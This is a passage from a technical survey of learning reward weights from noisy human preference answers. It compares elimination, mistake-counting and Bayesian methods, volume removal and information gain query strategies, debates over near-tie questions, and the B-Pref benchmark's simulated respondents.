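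A single misjudged question does limited damage, because the median moves on to other thresholds. The damage is greater if the respondent misjudges a whole range. Suppose someone with a true weight of 0.9 answers "below" for every threshold between 0.45 and 0.8, and correctly everywhere else. The system that asks at the median converges on 0.45, and all the answers it gets fit that value. The answer to a question about 0.85 would contradict it, but none of the earlier answers would lead the system to ask that question.

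Choosing thresholds at random wouldn't correct the estimate in this example either. 35 per cent of them would fall between 0.45 and 0.8, where the answers favour 0.45 over 0.9, and only 10 per cent would fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the answers favour 0.9. But one answer in ten would then contradict the estimate, and someone checking the data could notice this warning sign, which active selection removes.

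### Voting before cutting

*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an elimination method that tolerates some wrong answers. The method learns a neural-network reward for a robot instead of a short list of weights.

Each round starts with 16 reward networks that fit the answers so far. The robot plans movements using the average of their rewards, and the system cuts these movements into segments and pairs them up. It asks about a pair only if the networks differ enough on which segment is better. With the settings used, each segment must get the higher reward from at least 5 of the 16 networks.

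Once the system has a batch of ten answers, it holds a vote. Every candidate reward gets one vote for each answer in the batch that it agrees with. If the system assumes that at most a share $\gamma$ of the $N$ answers are wrong, it keeps the candidates with at least

$$\lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$$

votes, where the brackets mean rounding down. With ten answers and $\gamma = 0.2$, a candidate needs eight votes. One that falls short is out for good, and the next round draws its 16 networks from the survivors. In practice, the system searches for these networks with a smoothed version of the rule and then discards any that fail the exact one.

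Here is the vote for the single weight of 0.9, with a batch of three questions and a wrong answer about 0.5:

| Candidate weight | Agrees with "above 0.25" | Agrees with "below 0.5" (wrong) | Agrees with "above 0.75" | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | no | yes | no | 1 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | yes | no | no | 1 |
| 0.75 to 1 | yes | no | yes | 2 |

No candidate agrees with all three answers, so strict elimination would leave nothing. If the system allows for one mistake, two separate pieces remain, and one of them contains 0.9. Suppose the system asks about 0.35, 0.6 and 0.85 in the next batch and gets three correct answers. The lower piece agrees with at most one of them, so the system eliminates it. The whole upper piece remains, including the weights between 0.75 and 0.85, which conflict with one of the correct answers. Allowing for a mistake therefore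 means that each batch eliminates fewer candidates.

Xie and colleagues prove that with $\gamma = 0$, a single false answer excludes the true reward from every later round. They also prove that the true reward always survives if no batch contains more false answers than $\gamma$ allows. This condition is hard to meet. If each answer independently has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, about a third of all batches of ten contain more than two wrong answers. At least one such batch is practically certain over the 120 batches that the researchers planned for a walking robot with noisy answers. In their simulations, they flipped randomly chosen answers in each batch and set $\gamma$ to the true error rate. This seems to mean that every batch contained exactly the permitted number of errors, whereas a person who gets tired halfway through would not spread mistakes so evenly.

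The results are still impressive. The comparison method fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers, and the scores are averages over five runs. Xie and colleagues flip 30 per cent of the answers, which corresponds to 60 per cent random answers in the MORAL experiment, because a random answer is wrong only half the time.

| Task (score with the true reward) | Method | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
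|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (149) | Bradley–Terry | 143 | 101 | 52 | 43 |
| | Batch cutting | 138 | 137 | 131 | 111 |
| Walking (473) | Bradley–Terry | 444 | 421 | 402 | 277 |
| | Batch cutting | 459 | 441 | 447 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up (210) | Bradley–Terry | 107 | 86 | 84 | 69 |
| | Batch cutting | 135 | 148 | 118 | 107 |

Batch cutting was not robust to errors on every task. When a four-legged robot had to learn to stand on its hind legs, false answers lowered batch cutting's score from −44 to −76 and the comparison method's from −62 to −101.

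The Bradley–Terry model did so badly even though it allows for error and eliminates nothing. It allows for very little error when the gap between two options is large, and the researchers made it stricter by multiplying the rewards by 3 in two of the tasks in the table and by 10 in the cart task, where errors did the most damage. This fits the calculation for an assumed error rate that is too low, though the tasks differ in other ways. The experiment shows that batch cutting beats an overconfident model, but not that it beats every model that allows for error, because Xie and colleagues did not test a Bradley–Terry model with a built-in error rate, like the 10 per cent that Christiano and colleagues use.

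They also varied $\gamma$ on the walking task while keeping 20 per cent of the answers wrong. Performance dropped significantly with $\gamma = 0$ and hardly changed with $\gamma = 0.3$, so overestimating the error rate again did less harm than underestimating it. They expect a higher $\gamma$ to require more questions in general.

### Counting mistakes instead of deleting candidates

Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, go further and make no deletion permanent. Their system draws several thousand weight vectors in advance and counts how many answers each one contradicts. It treats a vector as plausible if its count is at most two above the lowest count. A vector that drops out can return if later answers raise the lowest count by more than they raise its own. Each question compares two options that are best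 according to different plausible vectors, and the system stops when all plausible vectors agree on the best option.

In the single-weight example, the value 0.9 gets only one mistake, from the first answer, while the values below 0.5 accumulate more as the thresholds move past them.

This is closer to the Bayesian approach than it looks. If the prior is flat and the error rate is a constant $\varepsilon$, the posterior is

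$$P(w \mid \text{answers}) \propto \left(\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{\text{mistakes}(w)}.$$

At an error rate of 10 per cent, each mistake makes a vector nine times less probable, so keeping every vector within two mistakes of the best means keeping those at least 1/81 as probable as the best. Counting mistakes ranks the vectors exactly as Bayes' rule would and doesn't require knowing the error rate, which matters only for deciding how many extra mistakes to tolerate.

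Escamocher and colleagues tested this on choices among 1,000 options, with 100 simulated respondents who answered 10 per cent of the questions wrongly. They compared it with a Bayesian method and an elimination method based on regret, which deletes any weights that an answer contradicts and recommends the option with the smallest worst-case loss. The table shows how often each method found the respondent's best option, with the average number of questions in brackets.

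| Number of criteria | Regret-based elimination | Most plausible vectors | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% (4.6) | 100% (10.7) | 97% (12.1) |
| 4 | 34% (7.8) | 100% (22.2) | 99% (17.9) |
| 5 | 34% (11.9) | 97% (30.4) | 97% (26.5) |
| 6 | 28% (16.7) | 100% (35.9) | 100% (35.9) |

Elimination used fewer than half as many questions, but only because it stopped once it had deleted all the alternatives, whether or not the deletions were correct. Its accuracy was not far from the probability of answering that many questions without a mistake, which is about 62, 44, 28 and 17 per cent for the four rows. One wrong answer was therefore usually enough to spoil the recommendation. With five or six criteria, accuracy was somewhat higher than that probability, presumably because some mistakes removed weights that did not affect which option was best.

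The two tolerant methods were about equally accurate, but counting mistakes took 0.04 seconds per question, while the Bayesian method took between 2.6 and 5.5 seconds. In a separate test with four criteria and a larger sample of vectors, counting mistakes found the best option every time when up to 15 per cent of answers were wrong, 94 per cent of the time when 20 per cent were wrong, and 88 per cent of the time when 25 per cent were wrong. Tolerating more than two extra mistakes should help at these higher error rates, but would require more questions.

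Escamocher and colleagues also prove that the chance of a wrong recommendation goes to zero as the number of tolerated extra mistakes, $\kappa$, grows. With $n$ candidate vectors, one of which answers every question as the respondent's true weights would, that chance is at most

$$\frac{n\,\lambda^{\kappa+1}}{1-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-2(1/2-\rho)^2},$$

where $\rho$ is an upper limit on the chance of error, which must be below one half. The bound is very loose. For 4,000 vectors and $\rho = 0.1$, it takes $\kappa = 39$ to get it below 5 per cent, although $\kappa = 2$ worked well in the experiments.

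The proof covers some errors that are partly persistent. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a wrong answer starts at 4 per cent and rises towards 8 per cent as the respondent repeatedly gets the same question wrong. The proof doesn't cover an error that the respondent makes every time the question is repeated, because the chance of a wrong answer is then 100 per cent.

### How many more questions errors cost

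Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, work out how many questions a system needs to learn the weights of $m$ objectives to within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth. With perfect answers, a number proportional to

$$m \log\frac{\sqrt{m}}{\varepsilon}$$

is enough. The system runs a binary search along each dimension of the weight space, so each extra digit of precision costs only a few more questions per objective.

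To deal with errors, their algorithm asks each question $T$ times and goes with the majority. If even the majority is unclear, it concludes that the true weights are close to the boundary it was testing and moves on to the next dimension. The number of repetitions grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(p_0 - \frac12)^2}, \qquad p_0 = F\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{m-1}}\right),$$

where $F$ turns the gap between two rewards into the probability of a right answer, as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The total is $T$ times the number of different questions, a factor that the paper's proof includes but the final bound leaves out. The total still grows only polynomially with $m$ and $1/\varepsilon$ under the Bradley–Terry model, so in the theorist's sense learning remains efficient.

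The difference can be very large. With three objectives, a target distance of 0.1 and perfect answers, the binary search takes about eight questions. Under the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1, $p_0$ is only 0.518, and the proof's formula gives about 65,000 repetitions of each question for 95 per cent confidence. Proofs like this one tend to overestimate the number, so a real system would need fewer. But if the respondent were wrong 10 per cent of the time on every question, seven repetitions of each would give a 98 per cent chance that all eight majority answers are right. Most of the repetitions are needed because errors are concentrated on near-ties, which a binary search approaches by design.

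The result rests on three strong assumptions. First, the system must be able to construct any pair of outcomes, whereas MORAL can only pick from its agent's runs. Second, $F$ must be known. Third, errors must be independent each time a question is repeated. If they are persistent, all $T$ repetitions give the same wrong answer, so the majority is wrong and the search discards the half that contains the true weights. The system then behaves like the eliminating system that got stuck at 0.5, but asks $T$ times as many questions.

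Ge and colleagues also show why it helps to choose the questions. A system that has to take whatever pairs it is given may never learn the weights, even from perfect answers. If one option in every pair is better on all objectives, every respondent who answers without error picks that option, whatever their weights. Errors can help in this case. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share of wrong answers shows how large the reward gap is, which gives some information about the weights. This works only if the error rate depends on the gap as it does in the model.

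### When a mistake shapes the next question

Market researchers have studied how early errors affect later questions in adaptive conjoint analysis, a survey method that estimates how much a buyer values each feature of a product. The software picks pairs of products that it estimates are about equally attractive to the respondent, who says which one they prefer and by how much.

Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that this way of choosing questions biases the estimates, even if the respondent's errors average out to zero. They prove it for a product with two features. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose feature 1 is worth 2 and feature 2 is worth 1. The first question compares a product that has only feature 1 with one that has only feature 2. The true difference is 1, but the respondent's answer is off by +2 or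 −2 with equal chance, so it is either 3 or −1.

If the first answer is 3, feature 2 looks less valuable. The software asks about it next because it seems closest in value to having nothing. That second answer is 1 on average, so the estimate for feature 1 averages 1 + 3 = 4. If the first answer is −1, feature 1 looks less valuable, so the software asks about it next. That second answer is 2 on average, so the estimate for feature 2 averages 2 + 1 = 3. Averaged over both cases, the estimates are 3 for feature 1 and 2 for feature 2.

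Both estimates are too high, and the ratio has shrunk from 2:1 to 3:2, so the bias affects the trade-off as well as the scale. If the software always asked about feature 2 next, the averages would be exactly right. Hauser and Toubia compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the prize. Similarly, the question that looks most balanced tends to be one whose balance the software has overestimated.

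They then simulated 1,000 respondents, each answering 20 adaptive questions about products with ten features. The estimates were 18 per cent too high for the least valuable feature and 12 per cent too high for the most valuable one. To check the explanation, they kept the same questions but drew new random errors for the answers, and the bias became statistically insignificant. Balanced questions therefore led to significant bias only when the answers contained the same errors that had determined the questions.

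In a survey about laptop bags, Hauser and Toubia estimated the respondents' own errors at about 21 per cent of total utility, so a bias of 12 to 18 per cent is roughly as large as the ordinary noise. The adaptive questions also produced 16 per cent larger response errors than a fixed set. However, the bias they proved concerns answers that say how much better one option is. They also tested adaptive questions that only ask which option is better, which is closer to how systems in this field work. With these questions and a different selection rule, they found no significant bias compared with fixed questions.

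Liu, Otter and Allenby (2007), in *Investigating Endogeneity Bias in Marketing*, reply that the problem disappears if the analysis uses the full likelihood, as Bayesian methods do. Danaf, Guevara and colleagues (2020), in *Endogeneity in adaptive choice contexts*, extend the argument to questions that ask for a choice. Write $X_k$ for the $k$-th question, $d_k$ for the answer and $\theta$ for the respondent's preferences. If the opening question $X_0$ does not depend on the respondent, the probability of everything that follows is

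$$P(d_0 \mid X_0, \theta)\prod_{k=1}^{m} Q(X_k \mid \text{earlier questions and answers})\; P(d_k \mid X_k, \theta).$$

The factor $Q$ describes how the system picks its next question. That choice depends only on the earlier questions and answers, not on $\theta$ itself, so $Q$ is the same for every candidate $\theta$ and cancels when the system compares candidates. Bayes' rule therefore needs no correction for how the system chose its questions.

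The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Hauser and Toubia ask whether the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average if the survey were repeated many times with the same true values. Danaf and colleagues ask whether it is consistent, meaning that it converges to the truth as the amount of data grows. A consistent estimate can still be biased in a short survey, and preference learning often has to rely on short surveys.

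The reply is also limited when answers are wrong, because it guarantees that the system draws the right conclusion from the questions it asked, but not that those questions were good. In the single-weight example, the Bayesian system handled the answers at 0.278, 0.401 and 0.470 correctly, but these questions were a poor way to find a weight of 0.9, and it asked them only because of the first mistake. The argument also needs the right model of the respondent. If the system assumes an error rate of 1 per cent and the true rate is 20 per cent, leaving out $Q$ is still valid, but the remaining factors are wrong, and how much harm that does depends on which questions the system asks.

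Finally, the analysis has to include every answer that influenced a later question. Danaf and colleagues show that leaving some out makes the estimates inconsistent, because the choice of the next question then carries information about the respondent that the likelihood ignores. They say Hauser and Toubia's simulation had this problem because it left out respondents' initial ratings of the features, which the software had used to choose questions. The same objection applies to a system that discards suspicious answers, because it may already have used them to choose later questions.

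## Questions that are too close to call: volume removal against information gain

In the examples so far, a mistake affected which questions the system asked next. The questions can also cause the mistakes, because some query strategies select questions that people tend to get wrong. Volume removal, the strategy in MORAL, is one of them. Bıyık and colleagues show why in *Asking Easy Questions* and propose information gain as a replacement.

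Their example is a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. At first, the person is equally likely to want any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits this range in half, as a binary search would, but nobody can see the difference. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 splits the range at the same point, and most people would find the question easy to answer.

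Suppose the reward falls by one point for every metre per second away from the person's ideal speed, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. If the question compares 4.9 with 5.1, the rewards differ by at most 0.2 points, so about 45 per cent of answers are wrong. If it compares 2.5 with 7.5, the rewards differ by 5 points for anyone whose ideal is outside that range, and the difference is small only for people whose ideal is close to 5. Averaged over all ideals, about 7 per cent of answers to this second question are wrong, yet volume removal gives both questions the same score.

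### Why two identical options get the top score

Let $\bar P(q)$ be the chance of answer $q$ averaged over the current posterior, which is also the system's best prediction of the answer. For a question with $K$ options, Bıyık and colleagues write the volume-removal score as

$$\mathbb{E}_q\,\mathbb{E}_w\big[1 - P(q \mid w)\big] = 1 - \sum_q \bar P(q)^2.$$

The "volume" is probability mass. Before rescaling, an answer lowers the total from 1 to $\bar P(q)$, and the score is the expected size of the drop. With two options and an average chance $p$ of picking the first, it becomes

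$$2p(1-p) = \tfrac12 - 2\left(p - \tfrac12\right)^2.$$

This score never exceeds one half, and it equals one half whenever $p$ is one half. MORAL's version, the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, ranks pairs in the same order.

Now suppose the two options are the same movement shown twice. Every respondent picks each with probability one half, whatever their weights, so $p$ is one half and the question gets the highest possible score. The same holds for $K$ identical options. Each has a probability of $1/K$, which gives a score of $1 - 1/K$, and no question can beat that, because the squares of $K$ numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum when the numbers are equal. (The proof in the paper squares each candidate's probability before averaging instead of after. That is a different quantity, but the theorem is true.)

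The system learns nothing from the answer to such a question. The answer halves the probability of every candidate, which removes half of the volume, but rescaling then restores each probability to its previous value.

Volume removal has nevertheless worked well in many robot experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the search for the next question, which usually stops at a local optimum where the two movements still differ and the question can be informative. A better search could therefore make the questions worse. Choosing from a pool of random pairs also helps, since the pool is unlikely to contain a pair of identical movements. But nothing in the score steers the system away from pairs that are almost identical.

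### What information gain measures instead

Information gain measures uncertainty about the weights as entropy, $H$, in bits, and scores a question by the expected drop. Because the information that an answer carries about the weights equals the information that the weights carry about the answer, the score can also take the form

$$I = H(q) - \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(q \mid w)\big].$$

The first term is how unsure the system is about what the respondent will say. The second is how unsure the respondents themselves would be, averaged over the candidate weights. For an answer with probability $p$, the entropy is

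$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Volume removal rewards unpredictable answers without checking where the unpredictability comes from. Information gain subtracts the part that comes from the respondent's own indecision. Both scores take about the same amount of computation.

The difference shows up when the candidate weights fall into two equally likely halves that answer differently:

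| Question | Chance of picking A, first half | Chance of picking A, second half | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical options | 50% | 50% | 0.500 | 0 | no right answer |
| Close call | 60% | 40% | 0.500 | 0.03 | 40% |
| Clear split | 95% | 5% | 0.500 | 0.71 | 5% |
| Uneven split | 95% | 20% | 0.489 | 0.48 | 12.5% |
| Foregone conclusion | 95% | 95% | 0.095 | 0 | 5% |

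For the clear split, the system assigns both answers equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. Each respondent's answer is nearly certain, with an entropy of $h(0.95) = 0.29$ bits, so the score is 0.71 bits. For identical options, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero, the lowest possible value.

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score, although their error rates range from 5 per cent to chance. It even ranks the uneven split below the question with identical options. Information gain does not simply favour easy questions. For example, everyone finds the question in the last row easy, but it scores low because everyone gives the same answer. In the robot example, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 yields about 0.007 bits, while comparing 2.5 with 7.5 yields about 0.74 bits.

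### Surprising answers and stopping too soon

Both strategies look only one question ahead. The 2019 paper claimed a guarantee that, for information gain, this comes close to the best possible sequence of questions, but Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) withdrew it in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Volume removal has such a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, so, as they note, little about learning follows from it.

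The guarantee would hold for information gain only if a question never became more valuable after other answers came in, but a surprising answer can raise a question's value. Suppose the system is 90 per cent sure that the respondent belongs to the first half of the table. The clear-split question is then worth 0.30 bits. If the respondent gives the unexpected answer, the probability of the first half falls to 32 per cent and that of the second rises to 68 per cent. Asking the same question again is then worth 0.64 bits.

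This also affects the stopping rule in both papers. The researchers assign each question a penalty, for example for the respondent's time, and the system stops as soon as no question is worth more than its penalty. They prove that this is optimal, but the proof adds up the value of a fixed list of questions and leaves out the option of deciding again after each answer. In the example, with a penalty of 0.31 bits per question, the rule stops immediately. A system that asked one more question, and continued only if the answer was surprising, would do about 0.03 bits better on average after penalties, because a surprising answer, which has a 14 per cent chance, leads to a question worth twice its penalty.

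The difference is small, but it matters when a system has learned from a wrong answer. The system may be confident because of that answer, and the rule then stops it just before the question that could have exposed the mistake. In simulations, however, the rule stopped close to the best point on average in all four test tasks, after Bıyık and colleagues had tuned the cost on 100 other simulated respondents.

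### Simulated respondents and the "about equal" option

The four tasks were an abstract control problem, a car driving near another car, a robot tossing objects into baskets, and a robot arm reaching past an obstacle. For each task, Bıyık and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights, simulated respondents' answers with the Bradley–Terry model, and measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

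Information gain learned faster than volume removal in every task. The simulated respondents also gave fewer wrong answers to its questions, especially in the early rounds. They made slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random questions, and more with volume removal than with either. The system chose from 500,000 random pairs, so a pair of exactly identical movements is unlikely to explain the result. When the system searched over all possible movements instead, the ranking was the same in three of the tasks.

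In these experiments, information gain had the advantage of a correct model, because the system predicted indecision with the same formula that produced the answers. Only part of the faster learning comes from fewer mistakes, since the system would learn more from questions chosen for information gain even if every answer were right. The comparison does not show how large that part is.

Another way to reduce mistakes is to let the respondent decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer to the model, with a parameter $\delta$ for the smallest difference that the respondent notices. If A's reward exceeds B's by $g$, the probabilities are

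$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta - g}}, \qquad P(B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\delta + g}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B).$$

Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the Bradley–Terry model. The experiments use $\delta = 1$. At a gap of 1, the respondent picks the worse option 12 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent under Bradley–Terry, and answers "about equal" 38 per cent of the time. Even when the two options are identical, the respondent picks one of them more than half the time.

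The extra answer also partly fixes volume removal. A question with identical options now has three answers with unequal probabilities and scores about 0.64, while a question with three equally likely answers would score 0.67. In the simulations, adding the extra answer reduced wrong answers and sped up learning under both strategies, though information gain still performed better.

Some of that improvement came from the "about equal" answers. When a respondent finds two very different movements equally good, the answer gives quite precise information about the trade-off between them. When the researchers had the system discard these answers, it learned more slowly in three tasks and about as fast in the fourth. Respondents differ in what they notice, so the researchers also tried values of $\delta$ between 0 and 2 that the system did not know, and it still learned faster than with forced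 choices.

### What participants found easy

Bıyık and colleagues then tested both strategies on people. Fifteen participants answered questions about the simulated car and the tossing robot, and 12 did so for a physical robot arm. In each task they answered 30 questions, 15 from each strategy in random order, without knowing which strategy had produced each question. They had to choose one of the two movements, with no "about equal" option.

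After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They more often said they could not tell the two options apart when the question came from volume removal. That difference was significant for the car (p < 0.05) and the tossing robot (p < 0.005), but not for the robot arm.

At the end, participants compared two movements for both the car and the tossing robot, one optimised for the weights learned with volume removal and the other for the weights learned with information gain. They preferred the information gain movement in both tasks (p < 0.05). The researchers left the arm out of this test because finding its best movement would have taken too long.

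The final comparison is the more important result because it shows that the choice of questions changed what the robot learned in a way that people could see. It does not show how many answers were wrong, because nobody knows a participant's true weights. Participants had ranked the task's features in plain language beforehand, to encourage consistent answers. Users who had not thought about their priorities first would probably have made more mistakes.

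Information gain relies on a model of the respondent to identify easy questions, and Bıyık and colleagues name the accuracy of this model as the main limit of their approach. The Bradley–Terry formula makes difficulty depend only on the reward gap. But a person may struggle to compare two movements that differ in the arm's speed, height and distance from the obstacle all at once, even when one movement is much better overall. The researchers therefore also tried a penalty that is lower for pairs in which one feature differs far more than the others, which should make it clearer what the question is about.

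### Are near-ties the best questions or the worst?

Choosing questions by information gain eventually leads to near-ties. Suppose the robot has learned that the ideal speed is between 4.5 and 5.5. Comparing 2.5 with 7.5 now gives a gap of at most 1 point, and about 38 per cent of answers are wrong. Moving the two speeds further apart does not widen the gap under this reward. As the posterior narrows, the remaining candidates predict the same answers to all the easy questions, so only the hard ones can separate them. This fits the simulations, where information gain reduced mistakes most in the early rounds.

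Two papers give opposite advice about questions that are too close to call. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that asking about near-ties is informative because they are the most ambiguous pairs. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that answers are unreliable when two options are nearly identical, and also when they are so different that people lose a common basis for comparison.

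Part of the disagreement arises because two options can tie for different reasons. In the delivery world, the runs (5, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 3) are tied for someone who weights all three tasks equally. A respondent who puts deliveries first would find the choice easy, so the answer reveals something about the weights. Two runs with the same counts are tied for everyone, so the answer reveals nothing. Bıyık and colleagues object to pairs that are tied for everyone, while Zhao and Jun mostly have in mind pairs that are tied only for some people.

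Their selection rule makes this clear. For every pair in a fixed pool, the system keeps an estimate of the reward gap and a margin of error around it. The pair is settled once that interval no longer contains zero, because the system then knows which option is better. Each round, the system asks about the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

A pair with an estimated gap of 2 and a margin of 1.5 scores −0.5 and needs no more questions, even though the estimate is imprecise. A pair with a gap of 0.1 and a margin of 0.4 scores 0.3. Many older strategies would choose the first pair because its margin is wider. Identical options have a gap and margin of zero, so they score zero, which is lower than any unsettled pair. The rule therefore favors near-ties without favoring identical options, the problem that Bıyık and colleagues found in volume removal.

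### What the system is trying to learn

Zhao and Jun want to get every pair in the pool right, and for that goal near-ties do need the most answers. They prove this for a case with $d$ pairs that reveal nothing about each other, where the gap is a small $\varepsilon$ for one pair and 1 for the rest. A strategy that always asks about the pair with the widest margin spreads its questions almost evenly, so the number it needs grows like $d/\varepsilon^2$. Their rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With ten pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 1,000 questions compared with 110, ignoring constants and logarithms.

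Whether settling near-ties is worth the extra effort depends on what the ranking is for. If a system gets a near-tie wrong, the respondent still gets an option that is almost as good, so a robot that only has to behave well can leave many near-ties unsettled.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that learning the exact weights can also be wasteful. Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, even if one weight matters only for a few movements. Suppose the household robot has two settings, 2 and 8 metres per second. It only has to find out whether the ideal speed is above or below 5, so questions that distinguish 8.1 from 8.2 are useless. Ellis and colleagues let the designer choose a measure of how well two reward functions agree, such as whether they rank movements alike. The system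 then picks the question whose answer should leave the remaining plausible reward functions in closest agreement. In their tests, this method was up to 85 per cent better than information gain at learning rewards that carry over to a new setting.

Nadagouda and colleagues instead try to find the respondent's ideal point, such as an ideal speed, in a space of options. They assume that people prefer options closer to their ideal, and a near-tie is useful only if it helps locate that point.

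### Two models of error

In Zhao and Jun's model, people often answer near-ties wrongly, but each answer is independent, so repeating the question enough times reveals which option they prefer. For a gap of 0.1, a person answers correctly 52.5 per cent of the time. The system would need about 1,100 answers to this question to be 95 per cent sure that the majority is right, unless answers about related pairs help. A person who sees the same pair 1,100 times will not judge it independently each time, so repeating the question may not remove the error. The theory also excludes exact ties, which no number of answers could resolve.

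Nadagouda and colleagues change the error model itself. If $a$ and $b$ are the distances from the respondent's ideal point to options A and B, then

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}, \qquad f = \frac{b^2 - a^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{a^4 + b^4}},$$

where $\sigma_0$ sets the amount of noise. The numerator measures how much closer A is, and the denominator grows as the options move away from the ideal. For someone whose ideal speed is 4 metres per second, with $\sigma_0 = 0.3$, the formula gives an error rate of 29 per cent for 4.9 against 5.1, 6 per cent for 2.5 against 7.5, and 16 per cent for 0 against 10. The Bradley–Terry version that they replace would make the last of these the easiest.

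Their method, Info-Synth, uses this model to construct the question directly instead of scoring a long list of pairs. It places the two options on opposite sides of the current best estimate, along the direction in which the system is most uncertain, then searches for the best distance between them. As a rule of thumb, in one dimension each option ends up about one standard deviation from the estimate. For a speed that could be anything from 0 to 10, the question would compare roughly 2.1 with 7.9.

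However, the model does not quite capture the idea behind it, because it has no smallest difference that a person can notice. If all distances shrink by the same factor, $f$ stays the same. As the system becomes more certain, Info-Synth moves the two options closer together. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.05, the method compares 4.95 with 5.05, which is the kind of question it was designed to avoid, yet the model still predicts answers as reliable as those to the first question. The "about equal" model handles this better because $\delta$ does not shrink as the system learns.

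### What the experiments can settle

Neither paper asked people new questions, so neither could observe which pairs people get wrong. Nadagouda and colleagues ran Info-Synth on artificial data with five simulated respondents per setting. It located the ideal point about as well as an older method when there was hardly any noise and better when there was more, although the older method assumes a different error model. They also used stored judgements of text summaries from three Reddit users, who had each compared between 837 and 1,874 pairs. A version of the method that picks from existing pairs predicted these judgements about as well as scoring every pair by information gain, in much less time. This comparison does not show whether its questions were easier.

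In the paper's third test, the system tuned three settings of a simulated wheeled robot to follow a path. Info-Synth reached the lowest tracking error in every reported condition. An automated respondent compared the robot's paths, choosing almost at random when the tracking errors were similar and almost always correctly when they were far apart. The paper, by contrast, assumes that people also make mistakes when options are very dissimilar. This is plausible for things like films or summaries, but these experiments provide no evidence for it.

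Zhao and Jun tested their rule on stored human judgements of chatbot answers, using a reward that is linear in features from a small language model. Over 50 runs, rewards learned with their rule predicted held-out judgements more accurately than those learned with five other strategies, including random selection. They also used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models gave their rule's picks the highest average scores, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. The theory relies on repeating questions to average out mistakes, which this test could not do because each pair had only one stored judgement.

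Zhao and Jun's artificial data come closest to testing the dispute. The pool had 60 easy pairs with large differences and 40 hard pairs whose options were nearly alike. One rival strategy, uncertainty sampling, always picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap and ignores the margin of error. It asked mostly about the hard pairs, which all differed along much the same direction, and learned so little about the other directions that many easy pairs remained unsettled. It did much worse than every other strategy, including random selection. A version of Zhao and Jun's method did best, but the comparison used 20,000 answers on 100 pairs, an average of 200 per pair, with errors drawn afresh for each answer.

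## B-Pref: simulated teachers who err in patterned ways

Simulated respondents err in whatever way the experimenter programs, so a query strategy that works with one may fail with another. Lee and colleagues built B-Pref to test for this. The benchmark runs the same tasks with six simulated respondents, one that is always right and five that each have a single flaw.

In two of the tasks, a simulated robot learns to walk, on two legs in one task and four in the other. In the other two, a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep an object to a target. The respondent compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, 50 time steps long for walking and 25 for the arm. It judges them by the reward that the task's designers wrote, which the learning system has no access to.

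### Five flaws

The respondent first adds up the rewards $r_t$ in a clip of $H$ steps:

$$G(A) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t(A).$$

If $\gamma = 1$, every step counts equally. The respondent then prefers clip A to clip B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a rationality parameter $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is a coin toss, and as $\beta$ grows the respondent becomes certain to pick the clip with the higher total. Each flawed respondent differs from the perfect one, Oracle, in one setting:

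| Respondent | How it answers | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Picks the clip with the higher total | β → ∞, γ = 1 |
| Stoc | Picks according to the formula | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Picks the better clip, then gives the opposite answer with probability ε | ε = 0.1 |
| Skip | Declines to answer if both totals are below a threshold | 10% of the agent's average per clip |
| Equal | Answers "equal" if the totals differ by less than a threshold | 10% of the agent's average per clip |
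| Myopic | Picks the higher total, but counts late steps more | γ = 0.9 |

The Mistake teacher is equally likely to err on every question. The Stoc teacher is wrong 38 per cent of the time when the two clips' totals differ by half a point and 0.7 per cent of the time when they differ by five, so its overall error rate depends on which clips are compared. The thresholds for Skip and Equal rise as the agent improves, and are 2.5 points for an agent that averages 25 points per clip.

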